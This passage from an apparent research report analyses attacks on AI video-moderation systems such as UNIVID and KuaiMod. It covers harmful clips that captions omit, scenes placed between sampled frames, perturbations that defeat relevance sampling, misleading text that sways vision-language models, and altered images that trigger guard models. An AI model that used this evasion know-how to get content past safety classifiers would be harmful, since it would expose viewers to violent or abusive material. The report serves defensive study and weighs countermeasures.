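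The system converts the new video's caption into an embedding a and compares it with the embedding b of each past case by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

A higher value usually means the texts are more alike. The system adds the three most similar cases to the prompt, with an instruction to consider how those cases were judged.

The caption therefore determines which precedents the model receives. "A customer punches a guard" would probably retrieve assaults on shop staff. "People stand at the entrance of a shop" would retrieve whichever violations resemble people standing about, which would help little in recognising the push.

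The collection contains only violations. If the system always adds three cases, as the description suggests, it judges even a harmless video alongside three violations. This may help explain why UNIVID-RAG wrongly flags more videos than UNIVID-Lite.

The entries in the collection come from human labels, not from UNIVID's captions. To add a false precedent, an attacker would therefore have to mislead the moderator who labelled the video as well as forge a caption.

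### Trend detection and advertising

The system stores the risk filter's embeddings and can reuse them when a dangerous trend appears, such as a "hot water pouring challenge". Staff can then train a small detector with fewer than 50 example videos. In a simulated test on dangerous behaviour in schools, a detector found 86.7 per cent of the violating videos when the embeddings included UNIVID's output, and 56.7 per cent without it. In both cases the researchers set the threshold so that 65 per cent of flagged videos were real violations.

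In a set of 40 training examples, one misleading caption would distort 2.5 per cent of the material. Errors can also persist in stored embeddings. If ByteDance fixed a weakness in UNIVID, it would still have to recompute the old embeddings to correct them.

UNIVID also produces keywords that the advertising system uses to match advertisements with suitable videos. Yang and colleagues report 81 per cent accuracy for this, again in simulation. UNIVID learned to write keywords as a separate task, so they do not necessarily repeat a mistake in the caption. However, the keywords and caption depend on the same vision encoder, so an adversarial perturbation that ruins the encoder's output would probably ruin both. A perturbation computed to produce one exact caption is less likely to change the keywords in a predictable way.

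A false keyword could cause a harmless video to lose its advertising, or put a well-known brand's ad next to a violent scene. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* presents moderation, including the company's trials of large language models, as a way to keep the app "brand-suitable".

### What the performance figures measure

According to the paper's abstract, the new system reduced leakage (violating videos that moderation misses) by 42.7 per cent and over-removal by 37.0 per cent. Both figures come from simulations, as the results section states. The table separates them from the figures that ByteDance reports from live operation.

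| Measure | Without UNIVID or before it | With UNIVID | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, weighted by views | 0.255% | 0.146% | Simulation |
| Over-removal rate | 35.4% | 22.3% | Simulation |
| Violations the risk filter finds | 72.3% | 78.2% | Simulation |
| Previously missed violations the risk filter finds | 33.3% | 59.8% | Simulation |
| Flagged videos that are real violations | 35.9% | 75.6% | Live operation, before and after launch |

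If leakage is the share of all views that go to missed violations, about 1,460 of every million views would go to such videos, down from 2,550.

Yang and colleagues do not define the over-removal rate. It is presumably the share of the system's actions that are mistaken, because a platform could not survive wrongly removing 35.4 per cent of all acceptable uploads. If so, more than one action in five would still be wrong.

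TikTok (2026) reports restoring fewer than 5 per cent of the videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025, a much more favourable figure. But that figure includes a wrongly removed video only if the platform discovers the mistake, often because the uploader appeals. The simulation may also have counted actions milder than removal.

In live use, the share of flagged videos that were real violations more than doubled, and the number of violations found rose by 11.5 per cent. These figures compare the periods before and after the launch, and Yang and colleagues do not describe a control group, so other changes made at the same time could account for part of the improvement.

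In the simulations, UNIVID-Lite marked about 134 of every 10,000 videos as violations and was right 85.4 per cent of the time, with about 114 correct decisions and 20 wrong ones. With the retrieved precedents, the system marked 148 and was right 78.3 per cent of the time, with about 116 correct decisions and 32 wrong ones. That is one or two more correct decisions and about twelve more wrong ones. The system with precedents also found slightly more of the violations that had previously slipped through, 53.6 per cent against 51.1 per cent, and Yang and colleagues recommend it where missing a violation is the greater concern.

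### How much the captions miss without an attack

To test the captions themselves, Yang and colleagues built CapBench, a collection of 17,210 videos, of which 11,476 break a rule. People corrected a reference caption for each video. Gemini 2.5 Pro then divided the reference into at most ten events and marked those that would be evidence of a violation. For one video, the events include three men riding one motorcycle and none of them wearing a helmet.

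Gemini also checked which of these events appeared in the caption that each model wrote. Recall is the share that did:

recall = violating events in the model's caption ÷ violating events in the reference.

Even without an attack, UNIVID's captions left out 45.7 per cent of the events that showed a violation. Its recall of 54.3 per cent was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.1 per cent and well above GPT-4.1's 36.1 per cent. An open model of similar design, without ByteDance's training on moderation, reached 13.0 per cent.

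The whole system does not necessarily miss 45.7 per cent of violating videos, because a caption can omit one violating event and still mention another. A caption that mentions the three men but not the missing helmets has a recall of one half, and the filter could still flag the video. If UNIVID missed each of two such events independently, it would miss both about 21 per cent of the time (0.457²). The real figure may well be higher, since whatever hides one event may hide the other. When a video has only one violating event, the caption has no other violation to mention, so detection depends more heavily on the system's other inputs.

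An omission should be easier for an attacker to cause than a particular false sentence, because omissions already happen nearly half the time and the model would almost never write that sentence by itself. Experiments on other video models show that careful placement of a scene can make omission much more likely. Omissions are also harder to investigate, because a platform cannot treat every incomplete caption as a sign of an attack.

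Unsupported statements are less common in UNIVID's captions, but not rare. For harmless videos, the reference captions supported 82.3 per cent of the events that UNIVID described, compared with 95.2 per cent for Gemini. Some of the remaining events may have been real details that the reference captions left out. Gemini also judged both sets of captions, which may have favoured its own. CapBench is an in-house collection, so outsiders can't readily repeat the test with another judge.

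### Where a false caption could spread

The table follows the caption through the system. Each possible effect is an inference from the design.

| Where the output goes | What a false caption could do | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk filter | Let a violation through, or flag a harmless video | Title, on-screen text and the specialised models; UNIVID-Lite can clear a false alarm |
| Retrieval of precedents | Supply irrelevant or misleading past cases | UNIVID-RAG also examines the frames |
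| Stored embeddings | Distort the examples used to train a trend detector | Staff can check the examples and recompute old embeddings |
| Advertising keywords | Attract the wrong advertisements, if the same alteration also affects the keywords | Keywords are a separate output |
| Human review | Lead a hurried reviewer to confirm the mistake | The reviewer can watch the video |

The filter doesn't depend on the caption alone. In the simulation it found 72.3 per cent of violations without UNIVID and 78.2 per cent with it. A useless caption might therefore do only limited harm, but a false one could do more, because the filter learned during training that captions are informative, and a description of a quiet scene counts as evidence that nothing is wrong. UNIVID helped most with violations that had previously gone undetected, so a false caption would be most likely to hide these.

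Several of the other signals are less independent than they look. The uploader writes the title and chooses the on-screen text. UNIVID-Lite examines the frames directly, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system works from selected frames and may miss a violation that appears in only one frame. If both models receive the same selection, UNIVID-Lite cannot catch a violation that UNIVID missed because the frame was left out.

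The two models may also share a vision encoder. In the training that Yang and colleagues describe, ByteDance adjusted UNIVID's projector and language model but apparently left the encoder unchanged. UNIVID-Lite comes from a smaller version with a different language model, and nothing suggests that its encoder differs. If the encoder is shared, a perturbation aimed at it could affect both the caption and the verdict.

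### What an attacker would have to overcome

ByteDance refuses to release UNIVID's weights, source code or training data, partly to avoid helping attackers. Attackers would have to steal the weights to use the white-box methods that have produced the most precise forgeries. They could still try a transfer attack, which has already misled commercial models whose internals were secret. The paper discloses the architecture, the even spacing of the frames and the prompts for the deciding models. An attacker who built a substitute model from these details would still lack the millions of training examples that distinguish UNIVID from public models.

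The attacker would also learn little from a failed attempt except that the video had been removed, so he might change the footage when the title had caused the removal.

Human moderators are supposed to be another safeguard because they can compare a caption with the video, but most removals happen without them. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) gives TikTok's figures for the first half of 2026, when the platform removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1 per cent of them without human review. It had 3,738 moderators covering the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. These figures cover all of TikTok's automated systems, so they do not show how often UNIVID was involved, but they suggest that a person usually reads the caption only after the decision, if at all.

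### Other systems on short-video platforms

TikTok's previous system had no captions to pass on. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, describe how a small, cheap model compared each upload with a bank of known high-risk videos and discarded 97.5 per cent of the traffic. A larger model then answered a yes-or-no question about each remaining video. If ℓ_Y and ℓ_N are its raw scores for "yes" and "no", the probability of a violation was

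p = e^(ℓ_Y) / (e^(ℓ_Y) + e^(ℓ_N)).

An attacker would only have had to change the difference between two scores, which is easier than dictating a sentence. But a wrong answer about one issue left no description for other products to reuse. In a live comparison covering twelve kinds of violation, the system acted on 41 per cent more videos, with higher precision. Wang and colleagues warn that the lightweight first stage could still miss violations. UNIVID's risk filter has the same weakness, even though UNIVID captions every video.

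Another TikTok model, in production by June 2026, processes sound directly instead of relying on a transcript. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* that transcripts omit tone of voice and background noise, so a system that relies on them may miss a violation or wrongly remove a video because of threatening words in a harmless scene.

Direct use of sound raised the score for sexual violations from 0.447 to 0.554 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. The score for violence rose from 0.559 to 0.580, a small gain compared with the statistical uncertainty. Ye and colleagues do not explain how their model works alongside UNIVID. If both judge the same upload, an attacker who has forged the visual description would still have to deal with the evidence in the soundtrack.

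The closest parallel outside ByteDance is KuaiMod, which the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou uses. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it judges about 600,000 videos a day. Yang and colleagues wrongly list it among projects tested only offline. KuaiMod first writes a description of the video, then checks the title, on-screen text and speech transcript for violations. Because the same model writes the description before the rest of its reasoning, a mistake in the description could affect everything that follows, although the model still has access to the video frames.

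If the case remains unclear, KuaiMod considers viewers' comments, which UNIVID's published design does not use. A perturbation that fools the model will not fool people who have watched the video, although an uploader could ask friends to post reassuring comments. In one live test, Kuaishou applied KuaiMod only to videos with more than five user reports and removed the violating ones from promotion. User reports then fell by 24 per cent on one version of the app and 19 per cent on another. Checking only videos with several reports protects most uploads from a mistaken description, but an attacker whose video attracts few reports would not have to deceive the model.

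Kuaishou also feeds KuaiMod's judgments into its recommendation system, which can show some borderline videos to adults while keeping them from children. The company says it still filters out videos that are illegal or severely harmful. A false description that made a disturbing video look harmless could therefore affect both whether the video stays in circulation and who sees it.

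## Harmful scenes that the generated text leaves out

To get a violent scene past a filter, an uploader only needs the caption to omit it. Cao and colleagues tested how often captions omit a harmful clip shown openly in an ordinary video. Their attacker never queries the model.

The researchers took 200 ordinary videos and ten clips each of violence, crime and pornography, and combined them in three ways. In one version, the harmful clip replaced four seconds of the video at a random point and filled the screen. In another, it played throughout in a corner window a fifth as high and wide as the picture. In the last, it covered the whole video as a half-transparent layer. They then asked five open models a question such as "Does this video contain violence?" and counted every "no" as an omission. The table gives the average omission rates across the models.

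| Insertion | Violence | Crime | Pornography | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four seconds, full screen | 99% | 91% | 100% | 97% |
| Corner window, throughout | 98% | 87% | 76% | 87% |
| Half-transparent layer, throughout | 93% | 82% | 93% | 89% |

The lowest rate for any model was 41 per cent, for pornography in the corner window. Cao and colleagues name three causes: the models receive too few frames, compress each frame too much, and use the visual evidence too little when they write.

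### How often a frame falls inside the scene

A system that samples frames sparsely can miss short scenes. Suppose it takes one frame every g seconds, and a scene lasting d seconds starts at a random moment. If the scene is shorter than g seconds, the chance that at least one frame falls inside it is d/g. A scene that lasts g seconds or longer always contains at least one sampled frame.

With 16 frames over two minutes, the gap between frames is 8 seconds, so a four-second scene has a 50 per cent chance of appearing in one. With the same 16 frames, the chance falls to 10 per cent for a ten-minute video and below 2 per cent for an hour. An uploader who knows exactly when the system takes its frames can place the scene in a gap. A platform can prevent this by starting its sampling at a random moment. If the gap is no longer than the scene, at least one frame will always capture it. Predictable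 sampling can also give an inserted image too much weight, as a 2017 test on a commercial Google service showed.

Sampling alone cannot explain omission rates above 90 per cent. Let q be the chance that no frame falls inside the scene, and r the omission rate when at least one does. The overall rate is

q + (1 − q) · r.

ShareGPT4Video, one of the five models, takes 16 frames from each video. For a two-minute video q is about 0.5, so sampling alone should cause an omission rate of about 50 per cent. The measured rate was 98 per cent, which means that r must be about 0.96. On this estimate, the model answered "no" nearly every time even when its frames included the scene. LLaVA-Video-7B missed 95 per cent of the inserted scenes. It normally takes one frame a second, so it received about four frames of each scene if the researchers kept that setting.

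*Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) later measured this more directly by counting the harmful frames that each sampling method selected. With 32 evenly spaced frames from videos slightly over two minutes long, about 0.9 frames should come from a four-second scene, and the measured average was 0.92. Missing frames could therefore explain an omission rate of roughly 8 per cent, but the rate was 87.5 per cent in a small related test with the newer model Qwen3-VL.

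### Why a model misses a scene it has received

Compression is most likely to matter for the corner window. When a model shrinks a frame's grid of visual tokens from 14 by 14 to 7 by 7, the window goes from about 8 tokens to about 2. The window still fills 4 per cent of the frame, but two tokens carry much less detail than eight and may also contain parts of the harmless picture around it.

The researchers enlarged the window in 50 videos to find out how big it had to be for LLaVA-Video-7B to recognise the clip. The omission rate fell below 20 per cent for all three kinds of content once the window was half the height and half the width of the picture, or a quarter of its area. A viewer would have noticed the scene in a much smaller window.

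The transparent layer is better evidence for the third cause. The harmful scene was in every frame and covered the whole picture, so neither a gap between frames nor a small window can explain the omissions. However, the layer blends two scenes, and that alone might prevent a model from recognising either one.

If training has made a model likely to answer "No" to questions of this kind, the visual tokens have to shift the probabilities a long way before it answers "Yes". Cao and colleagues tested whether the evidence was available to LLaVA-Video-7B by checking whether the output of its vision encoder, SigLIP, was enough on its own to tell harmful videos from harmless ones. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless videos for each kind of content. The encoder and the full model recognised harmless videos about equally well, but the full model recognised far fewer of the harmful ones.

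This result shows that the encoder's output contained information that the answer did not reflect. It is weaker evidence about where that information was lost, because the output is compressed after it leaves the encoder. The comparison does not show whether compression removed the information or the language model did not use it. The comparison may also have favoured the encoder. Researchers usually test an encoder by training a small classifier on its output, and a classifier trained to make one distinction has an easier task than a model that must answer any question.

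Another, simpler explanation for the four-second scenes is that a single harmful frame among 32 makes up only 3 per cent of the model's input, so the model may treat it as a detail. UNIVID may similarly miss a violation visible in only one frame.

### What the answer "no" measures

The omission study is about summaries that fail to warn people, but its main figures come from asking a yes-or-no question. A direct question tells the model what to look for, so free captions might mention the scenes even less often. However, a model can caption a scene without deciding whether it counts as "crime". It might describe a man climbing through a window without calling him a burglar, and a moderation filter could still act on that description.

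Cao and colleagues also tried open instructions such as "Describe any violent scenes." They report that the models still failed, but give no rates. In their later study, which used altered clips, requests for a summary often produced more omissions than direct questions did. This result supports the concern about captions, though it comes from a different attack.

A model can correctly answer "yes" and still misdescribe the scene. When a model gave the right answer, the researchers asked it when and where the scene occurred and what happened. In all nine examples they print, the time was wrong. For one video that contained an abduction, the model described a person holding a red object while someone else lay on a couch. A reviewer who relied on that description would probably look at the wrong part of the video and miss the abduction. Nine selected examples do not give an error rate, but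 they suggest that the study would have found more omissions if it had required a correct description.

The study does not report how often each model recognises the same harmful clips when they are shown whole, so it lacks a proper baseline. The closest figures come from the corner-window test, in which the researchers eventually enlarged the clip to fill the picture. LLaVA-Video-7B then recognised the pornography, but its results for crime still fluctuated. The study gives no such figures for the other four models, so some of their omissions may have nothing to do with the insertion.

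Models make mistakes about harmful videos even without an attack. On *HarmVideoBench* (2026), a set of 4,137 multiple-choice questions about 1,379 videos, one model averaged 61.7 per cent before its developers added a method for retrieving extra context.

The five models are from the 2024 generation, although the final version of the study appeared in March 2026. The later study tested three newer open models, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2. Given 32 evenly spaced frames from altered clips, they missed between 93 and 97 per cent of the scenes, so newer models still have this weakness. But Qwen3-VL normally accepts up to 2,048 frames, and the researchers limited it to 32. Their result applies to platforms that limit frames in the same way to save money, but not to every use of the model.

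Neither study tested commercial models. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) reports results for two recent ones on a different problem, recognising harm that is spread across a video. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 17.9 per cent of the harmful videos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recognised 11.2 per cent. With a taxonomy of harms as a guide, they recognised 44.3 and 14.5 per cent. An assault that fills the screen for four seconds should be easier to recognise, so these rates are weak evidence of how often commercial models would miss one.

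### Denser sampling

Google's developer documentation, which covers models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash, gives a default sampling rate of one frame per second. A four-second scene therefore supplies about four frames, however long the video is. Google warns that this rate may miss details in fast action and lets developers change it.

Each extra frame adds 66 visual tokens to Gemini's input at low resolution and 258 at higher resolution. The table applies these figures to a two-minute video with a four-second scene.

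| Frames | Gap | Frames from the scene, on average | Visual tokens, low resolution | Visual tokens, higher resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 seconds | 0.5 | 1,100 | 4,100 |
| 31 | 4 seconds | 1 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 120 | 1 second | 4 | 7,900 | 31,000 |
| 600 | 0.2 seconds | 20 | 40,000 | 155,000 |

The scene makes up about 3 per cent of the frames in every row. Cao and colleagues argue that this share, rather than the number of harmful frames, determines whether a model recognises the scene. If they are right, denser sampling ensures that the model receives frames from the scene but does little to make the model report it. In their original study, they tried denser sampling, selection by relevance and separate image checks, but the omission rate stayed between 71 and 95 per cent. They do not give a figure for each remedy.

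Tests on brief events unrelated to moderation support the same conclusion, though less strongly. In *Moment-Video* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9 per cent of the questions correctly at one frame per second, 38.3 per cent at five and 36.6 per cent at 16. For open models, two people checked whether the frames chosen at eight per second contained enough evidence to answer 300 of the questions. The frames were sufficient for at least 278, but the models answered only 21 to 32 per cent of those correctly.

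*The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) compared frames sampled at regular intervals with frames centred on each event. In a task that involved counting a ball's bounces, centred frames raised the share of exactly correct answers from 19.5 per cent to as much as 68.6 per cent, while denser regular sampling helped only when there were few bounces. Centring the frames required advance knowledge of when each bounce happened, which a moderation system does not have. Still, the result suggests that choosing better frames can help more than using more of them.

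### Choosing frames by relevance

A relevance-based sampler takes many candidate frames, usually at least one a second. A smaller model then gives each frame f a score r(f, q) for how well it matches a query q, and the sampler passes the N highest-scoring frames to the video language model. If the query mentions violence, frames of a fight should rank near the top.

Cao and colleagues tested three such samplers with six open models, six kinds of harmful content and N = 32. They also tried a transfer attack, in which an adversarial perturbation lowered the harmful clip's relevance scores. The table gives average omission rates for four-second scenes.

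| How the system chooses frames | Unaltered clip | Clip with perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | Roughly 90% | 96.5% |
| By relevance, avoiding similar frames | 42.2% | 90.5% |
| By relevance, spread over the video | 30.2% | 88.8% |
| By relevance alone | 16.7% | 90.5% |

The results for unaltered clips also help with the missing baseline. LLaVA-Video-7B missed every violent scene in the original study, but only 9 per cent with the sampler that used relevance alone. That sampler usually passed on nearly all of the four available harmful frames, which made up about a tenth of the model's input. The model could evidently recognise most of the violence when it received enough harmful frames, so an inability to recognise the clips is unlikely to explain its earlier omissions.

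These rates probably overstate how well the samplers would work in practice. The researchers gave each sampler a description of the harmful clip as its query, which may explain why relevance-based sampling did so much better here than in their original study. A platform does not know in advance what an uploader has hidden, and a general question about violence would separate the harmful frames from the rest less clearly.

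The perturbation removes most of the benefit. The researchers inspected the clips and report that viewers can still recognise the scene, but they did not test this with other people. They say the attack succeeds because the harmful frames receive low scores, so the sampler drops them before they reach the video language model.

That explanation fits some of the measurements better than others. The sampler that spreads its frames over the video selected about half as many harmful frames after the perturbation. The sampler that avoids similar frames, which calculates relevance with a different model, selected just as many as before, yet its omission rate still rose from 42.2 to 90.5 per cent. Presumably the perturbation also makes the frames harder for the video language models to interpret. If so, a platform would need to harden the vision encoder as well as protect the relevance score.

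Compression weakens the attack. Re-encoding the altered videos with ordinary settings lowered the omission rate from 94 per cent to between 77 and 83 per cent. Reducing the videos to 360p lowered it to 46 per cent, not far above the average of 30.2 per cent for unaltered clips with the same sampler. The evidence here is better than for attacks that forge sentences, but the researchers simulated a platform's processing and did not upload the videos to one.

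The researchers tried seven defences. The most effective, which combined relevance scores from several models, reduced the omission rate from 93.2 to 77.5 per cent, but they expect an attacker who knew about it to cause more omissions. Their other suggestions include randomly varying the number of frames and checking a random sample of the discarded frames.

### When the model decides what to watch

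The later study did not cover commercial models because their published descriptions mentioned only uniform sampling. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) has since described a mode in which the model itself chooses which parts of a video to examine, at what frame rate, and whether to use the picture, sound or transcript. The mode became available to developers in September 2026, and Google plans to use it in the Gemini app and in YouTube's "Ask YouTube" feature.

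Lower cost is a strong reason to use it. Google claims it cuts token use by up to 88 per cent and cost by up to 66 per cent. PPC Land (2026) reports that on one test with long videos, tokens per query fell from 397,600 to 47,700, while accuracy rose slightly from 87.5 to 88.5 per cent. These are Google's own results, and the tests used ordinary questions about videos rather than hidden scenes.

The mode could help or harm moderation. A model prompted to search for violence can return to a suspicious moment and examine it at a higher frame rate. But if the prompt is for a summary of a cooking lesson, the model might read the transcript, load a few frames of the kitchen and never examine the four seconds that contain a violation. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. Google still recommends fixed sampling for developers who need precision across an entire clip, as moderation systems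 do when the location of a possible violation is unknown.

### Separate image checks

A platform can also run a separate image model on individual frames. An image model can keep more detail than a video model that compresses its tokens. It also classifies each frame separately, so it can flag one frame of an assault among 30 harmless ones.

Such checks do not require a platform to examine every frame. Cao and colleagues doubt that the checks can solve the problem, because examining every frame is impractical, but in a two-minute video, 31 evenly spaced frames are enough to include at least one from any four-second scene. Random selection is less efficient, since 16 random frames would include one with a probability of about 42 per cent, and it would take 89 to reach 95 per cent. It is better to space the frames regularly from a random starting point, which an uploader cannot predict.

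The check must also select its own frames. In the later study, a separate detector reduced the omission rate only from 93.2 to 85.2 per cent. It examined the frames that the compromised sampler had chosen, so it could not detect scenes that the sampler had discarded.

Image checks require extra computing and also cause false alarms. If an image model wrongly flags one harmless frame in a thousand and the errors are independent, checking 31 frames per video would flag about 3 per cent of harmless videos, and checking 120 would flag about 11 per cent. The true figures would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so the errors would tend to fall in the same videos. A platform could send flagged videos to a more careful model instead of removing them, but it would need to pay for that model too.

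## Altered videos that change a moderation verdict

Models such as ByteDance's UNIVID-Lite judge a video directly, without writing a caption first, and an attacker can try to change the verdict in either direction. One attacker may want a violation to pass, like the inserted clips that models so often missed. The guard's employer might instead prefer a false alarm, because if the platform removes the bystander's clip, he no longer has to worry about its caption.

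### False descriptions of unaltered videos

In *Watch, Listen, Understand, Mislead*, Mustakim, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested both directions on 1,009 YouTube Shorts. They describe an attack on picture, sound and overall meaning together, but they only added false descriptions to the text that the model received with each video and left the videos unaltered.

The videos lasted between 10 and 90 seconds. Four people labelled each one appropriate or inappropriate, mainly according to whether it contained abuse or demeaned people for their identity. They labelled 54.9 per cent inappropriate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then drafted three false descriptions, one each for the picture, the sound and the overall meaning, and the researchers edited them. The descriptions made harmful videos sound innocent and harmless ones sound disturbing.

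Text that flatly denied what the video showed often failed because models detected the mismatch. Text that kept the facts but changed their meaning, for example by describing laughter as mockery, worked better. The employer would therefore do better to claim that the guard and the customer were rehearsing a stunt than that nobody was pushed.

Each model received five frames, a transcript, the false text and a description of the sound, and wrote an explanation of what the video conveyed. The model then decided whether the video was appropriate, using only its own explanation. This second step resembles moderation by caption, because the verdict depends entirely on generated text.

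The table gives the share of wrong verdicts for six of the ten models and the average for all ten. The last two columns break down the combined results for the three false descriptions.

| Model | Picture only | Sound only | Meaning only | All three | Harmless videos flagged | Harmful videos approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 84% | 80% | 91% | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 85% | 79% | 90% | 81% | 97% |
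| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 86% | 83% | 93% | 92% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99% | 85% | 98% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 66% | 65% | 66% | 77% | 99% | 59% |
| LLaVA 13B | 46% | 21% | 49% | 93% | 95% | 94% |
| Average of all ten | 79% | 76% | 79% | 91% | 94% | 89% |

A model that guessed would be wrong about half the time, so an error rate of 91 per cent means the models were mostly following the false text. A single false description was usually enough to mislead them. Adding the other two made a large difference only for LLaVA 13B, and Gemma 3 4B made slightly more errors with the false picture description alone than with all three.

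Mustakim and colleagues conclude that larger models generally resist altered videos better, but the evidence comes mostly from Qwen, whose error rate was 92 per cent for the smaller version and 77 per cent for the larger. In three other families the larger model did better by less than one percentage point, and the larger LLaVA did worse than the smaller one.

The explanations behind the wrong verdicts sounded confident. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated the confidence of five models' explanations at 2.92 or higher out of 3 and judged that the explanations almost always matched the verdict. Both results are partly due to the study's design, because the prompt called for a firm judgment and the verdict came from the explanation alone. In an earlier version, where models gave the explanation and verdict together, they often explained a video accurately but gave it the wrong label, a contradiction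 that a reviewer could have noticed. The final version produced fewer contradictions, so a reviewer who read only the explanation would have had less reason to check the video.

The study does not report how often the models erred without the false descriptions, so they might have made some of these mistakes anyway. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, for example, may tend to call videos inappropriate. The researchers also wrote the entire prompt, including a warning that internet content can mislead. An uploader controls only fields such as the title and profile text, and a platform can label these as the uploader's words. The attack would probably succeed less often on a real platform, but the study is good evidence that these models give too much weight to text that accompanies a video.

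### Harmless pictures that trigger a guard model

Altered pixels can also cause false alarms. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this in still images, not video, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*. They attacked guard models, which check a user's picture and question before an AI service answers. In their scenario, an attacker, perhaps a competing service, puts altered but harmless-looking photographs online. When other people submit these photographs to the targeted service, its guard model refuses the requests.

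An attacker doesn't know what question will accompany a picture, so a change computed for a few sample questions may fail with others. He could instead make the vision encoder's output resemble its output for one violent photograph, but the result may then depend too much on the details of that photograph. Shi and colleagues' calculation raises the probability that the guard answers "unsafe" to sample questions and also moves the encoder's output towards its outputs for a varied collection of unsafe images.

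Researchers with full access to the models tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM on everyday photographs from two collections. The guards flagged at most 0.4 per cent of the unaltered pictures. When each pixel value could change by up to about 6 per cent of its range, the guards flagged 75.6 to 85.9 per cent, even with realistic requests that the researchers had not used to compute the changes. With half that limit, the rate was still 70.4 to 80.6 per cent. The researchers consider the changes invisible, based on side-by-side pictures and an automatic measure of visual difference.

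The attacker can also choose which offence the guard reports. In a separate test on two of the guards, the models assigned the attacker's chosen category, such as violence or sexual content, to 76.7 to 80.6 per cent of the harmless pictures. A false accusation of a sexual offence could harm an uploader more than a vague rejection. JPEG compression gave little protection, lowering one success rate from 78.4 to 71.2 per cent, while smoothing the picture lowered it to 61.4 per cent.

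Pictures altered to trigger one guard triggered another only 0.7 to 3.7 per cent of the time, which the researchers attribute to the guards' different vision encoders. They point out that this would benefit a competing service, because the pictures would not disrupt its own guard. A platform could defend itself by running a second guard with a different encoder and sending any picture on which the two disagree to a person, since they would disagree about most of the altered pictures. An attacker with access to both guards could try to fool both at once.

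A second model would help less against false descriptions, because the models that Mustakim and colleagues tested tended to fail on the same videos. An attacker could therefore test misleading text on a public model before using it on a platform.

Video might make false alarms easier to cause. Suppose a platform checks 31 frames separately and flags the video if any frame looks unsafe. If each altered frame has a 0.7 per cent chance of triggering an unfamiliar guard, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.993³¹, or about 20 per cent. At 3.7 per cent per frame, it is about 69 per cent. Both figures are too high because neighbouring frames look alike, and nobody appears to have tested this on video. A platform that adds frame checks to catch hidden scenes also gives an attacker more chances to cause a false alarm.

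### Who gains from a false alarm

The employer cannot edit the file that the bystander uploaded. He could publish altered stickers or background footage and hope that people he dislikes use them, much as in Shi and colleagues' scenario. He could also re-post a copy of the clip, altered to make the platform judge it a violation. If the platform compares new uploads with known violations, as TikTok's earlier system did, it might then flag the original too, unless a person checked the copy first. The guard could wear a printed patch designed to trigger a false alarm whenever somebody films him. These are inferences from the attacks described so far, and nobody appears to have demonstrated any of them on a platform.

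Viewers may also be able to interfere, because some video sites float their comments across the picture while it plays. In *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2021) added four such comments to each test video and searched for positions and transparency levels that made a model misidentify the action. Another model supplied the wording by describing the first frame. The study targeted three models that recognise human actions and did not test any moderation systems.

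The attack succeeded on 90.1 to 99.5 per cent of videos that the models had previously classified correctly, with comments that covered only 4.8 to 7.5 per cent of the picture on average. It took about 950 to 4,300 queries per video. Placing the comments at random succeeded on 69 to 98 per cent of videos with as many attempts, so these models were easy to fool even without careful placement.

A viewer would struggle to repeat this on a platform because trying thousands of comment arrangements would probably be noticed. If the platform stores comments separately from the video, its moderation model may never receive them as part of the picture. The researchers suggest removing overlaid text before analysis, but doing so might also remove a threat or web link added by the uploader.

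Hostile viewers have a simpler option when a moderation system uses comments as evidence, as Kuaishou's KuaiMod does in unclear cases. They could use a group of accounts to claim that a harmless stunt was a real assault. This might work, since other models readily accepted false interpretations, but there is no published test of it.

Other attackers may want to overload the reviewers. The table uses an invented platform that receives a million uploads a day, of which 0.5 per cent break the rules (about the share that TikTok removes). Its filter flags 80 per cent of the violations and 1 per cent of the harmless videos, and a person reviews everything it flags. An attacker then uploads 10,000 harmless videos altered to trigger the filter, which flags 80 per cent of them.

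| | Normal day | Day of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Real violations flagged | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless videos flagged | 9,950 | 17,950 |
| Videos to review | 13,950 | 21,950 |
| Share that are real violations | 29% | 18% |
| Reviewers needed, at one minute per video and eight hours a day | 29 | 46 |

An attacker who posts 10,000 altered videos raises uploads by 1 per cent and the reviewers' work by 57 per cent. If the platform has only 29 reviewers, about 8,000 videos are still waiting at the end of the day, and any real violations among them may stay online longer. The reviewers may also become quicker to dismiss alarms, most of which are false even on a normal day. The attacker would need enough accounts to post the videos without attracting attention, which may be harder than fooling the filter.

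On a platform that removes flagged videos automatically, the extra work comes later, when users appeal. The platform might not suspect an attack at first, because mistaken removals are already common. In ByteDance's simulations, over-removal was 22.3 per cent without any attacker.

### When a model is unsure

Platforms can save reviewers' time by sending them only the cases that a model is likely to get wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Zefr, trained a second model to estimate the probability that the first model's verdict is correct (*LLM Performance Predictors*, 2026). The second model uses the probabilities the first model assigns to the possible answers, its reported confidence, and whether it flags the evidence or the policy as unclear. If the estimated probability falls below a threshold, the case goes to a person.

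The threshold depends on what mistakes and reviews cost. In the simplest version, where a review always finds the right answer, a platform should pay for one when

(1 − s) · cost of a mistake > cost of a review.

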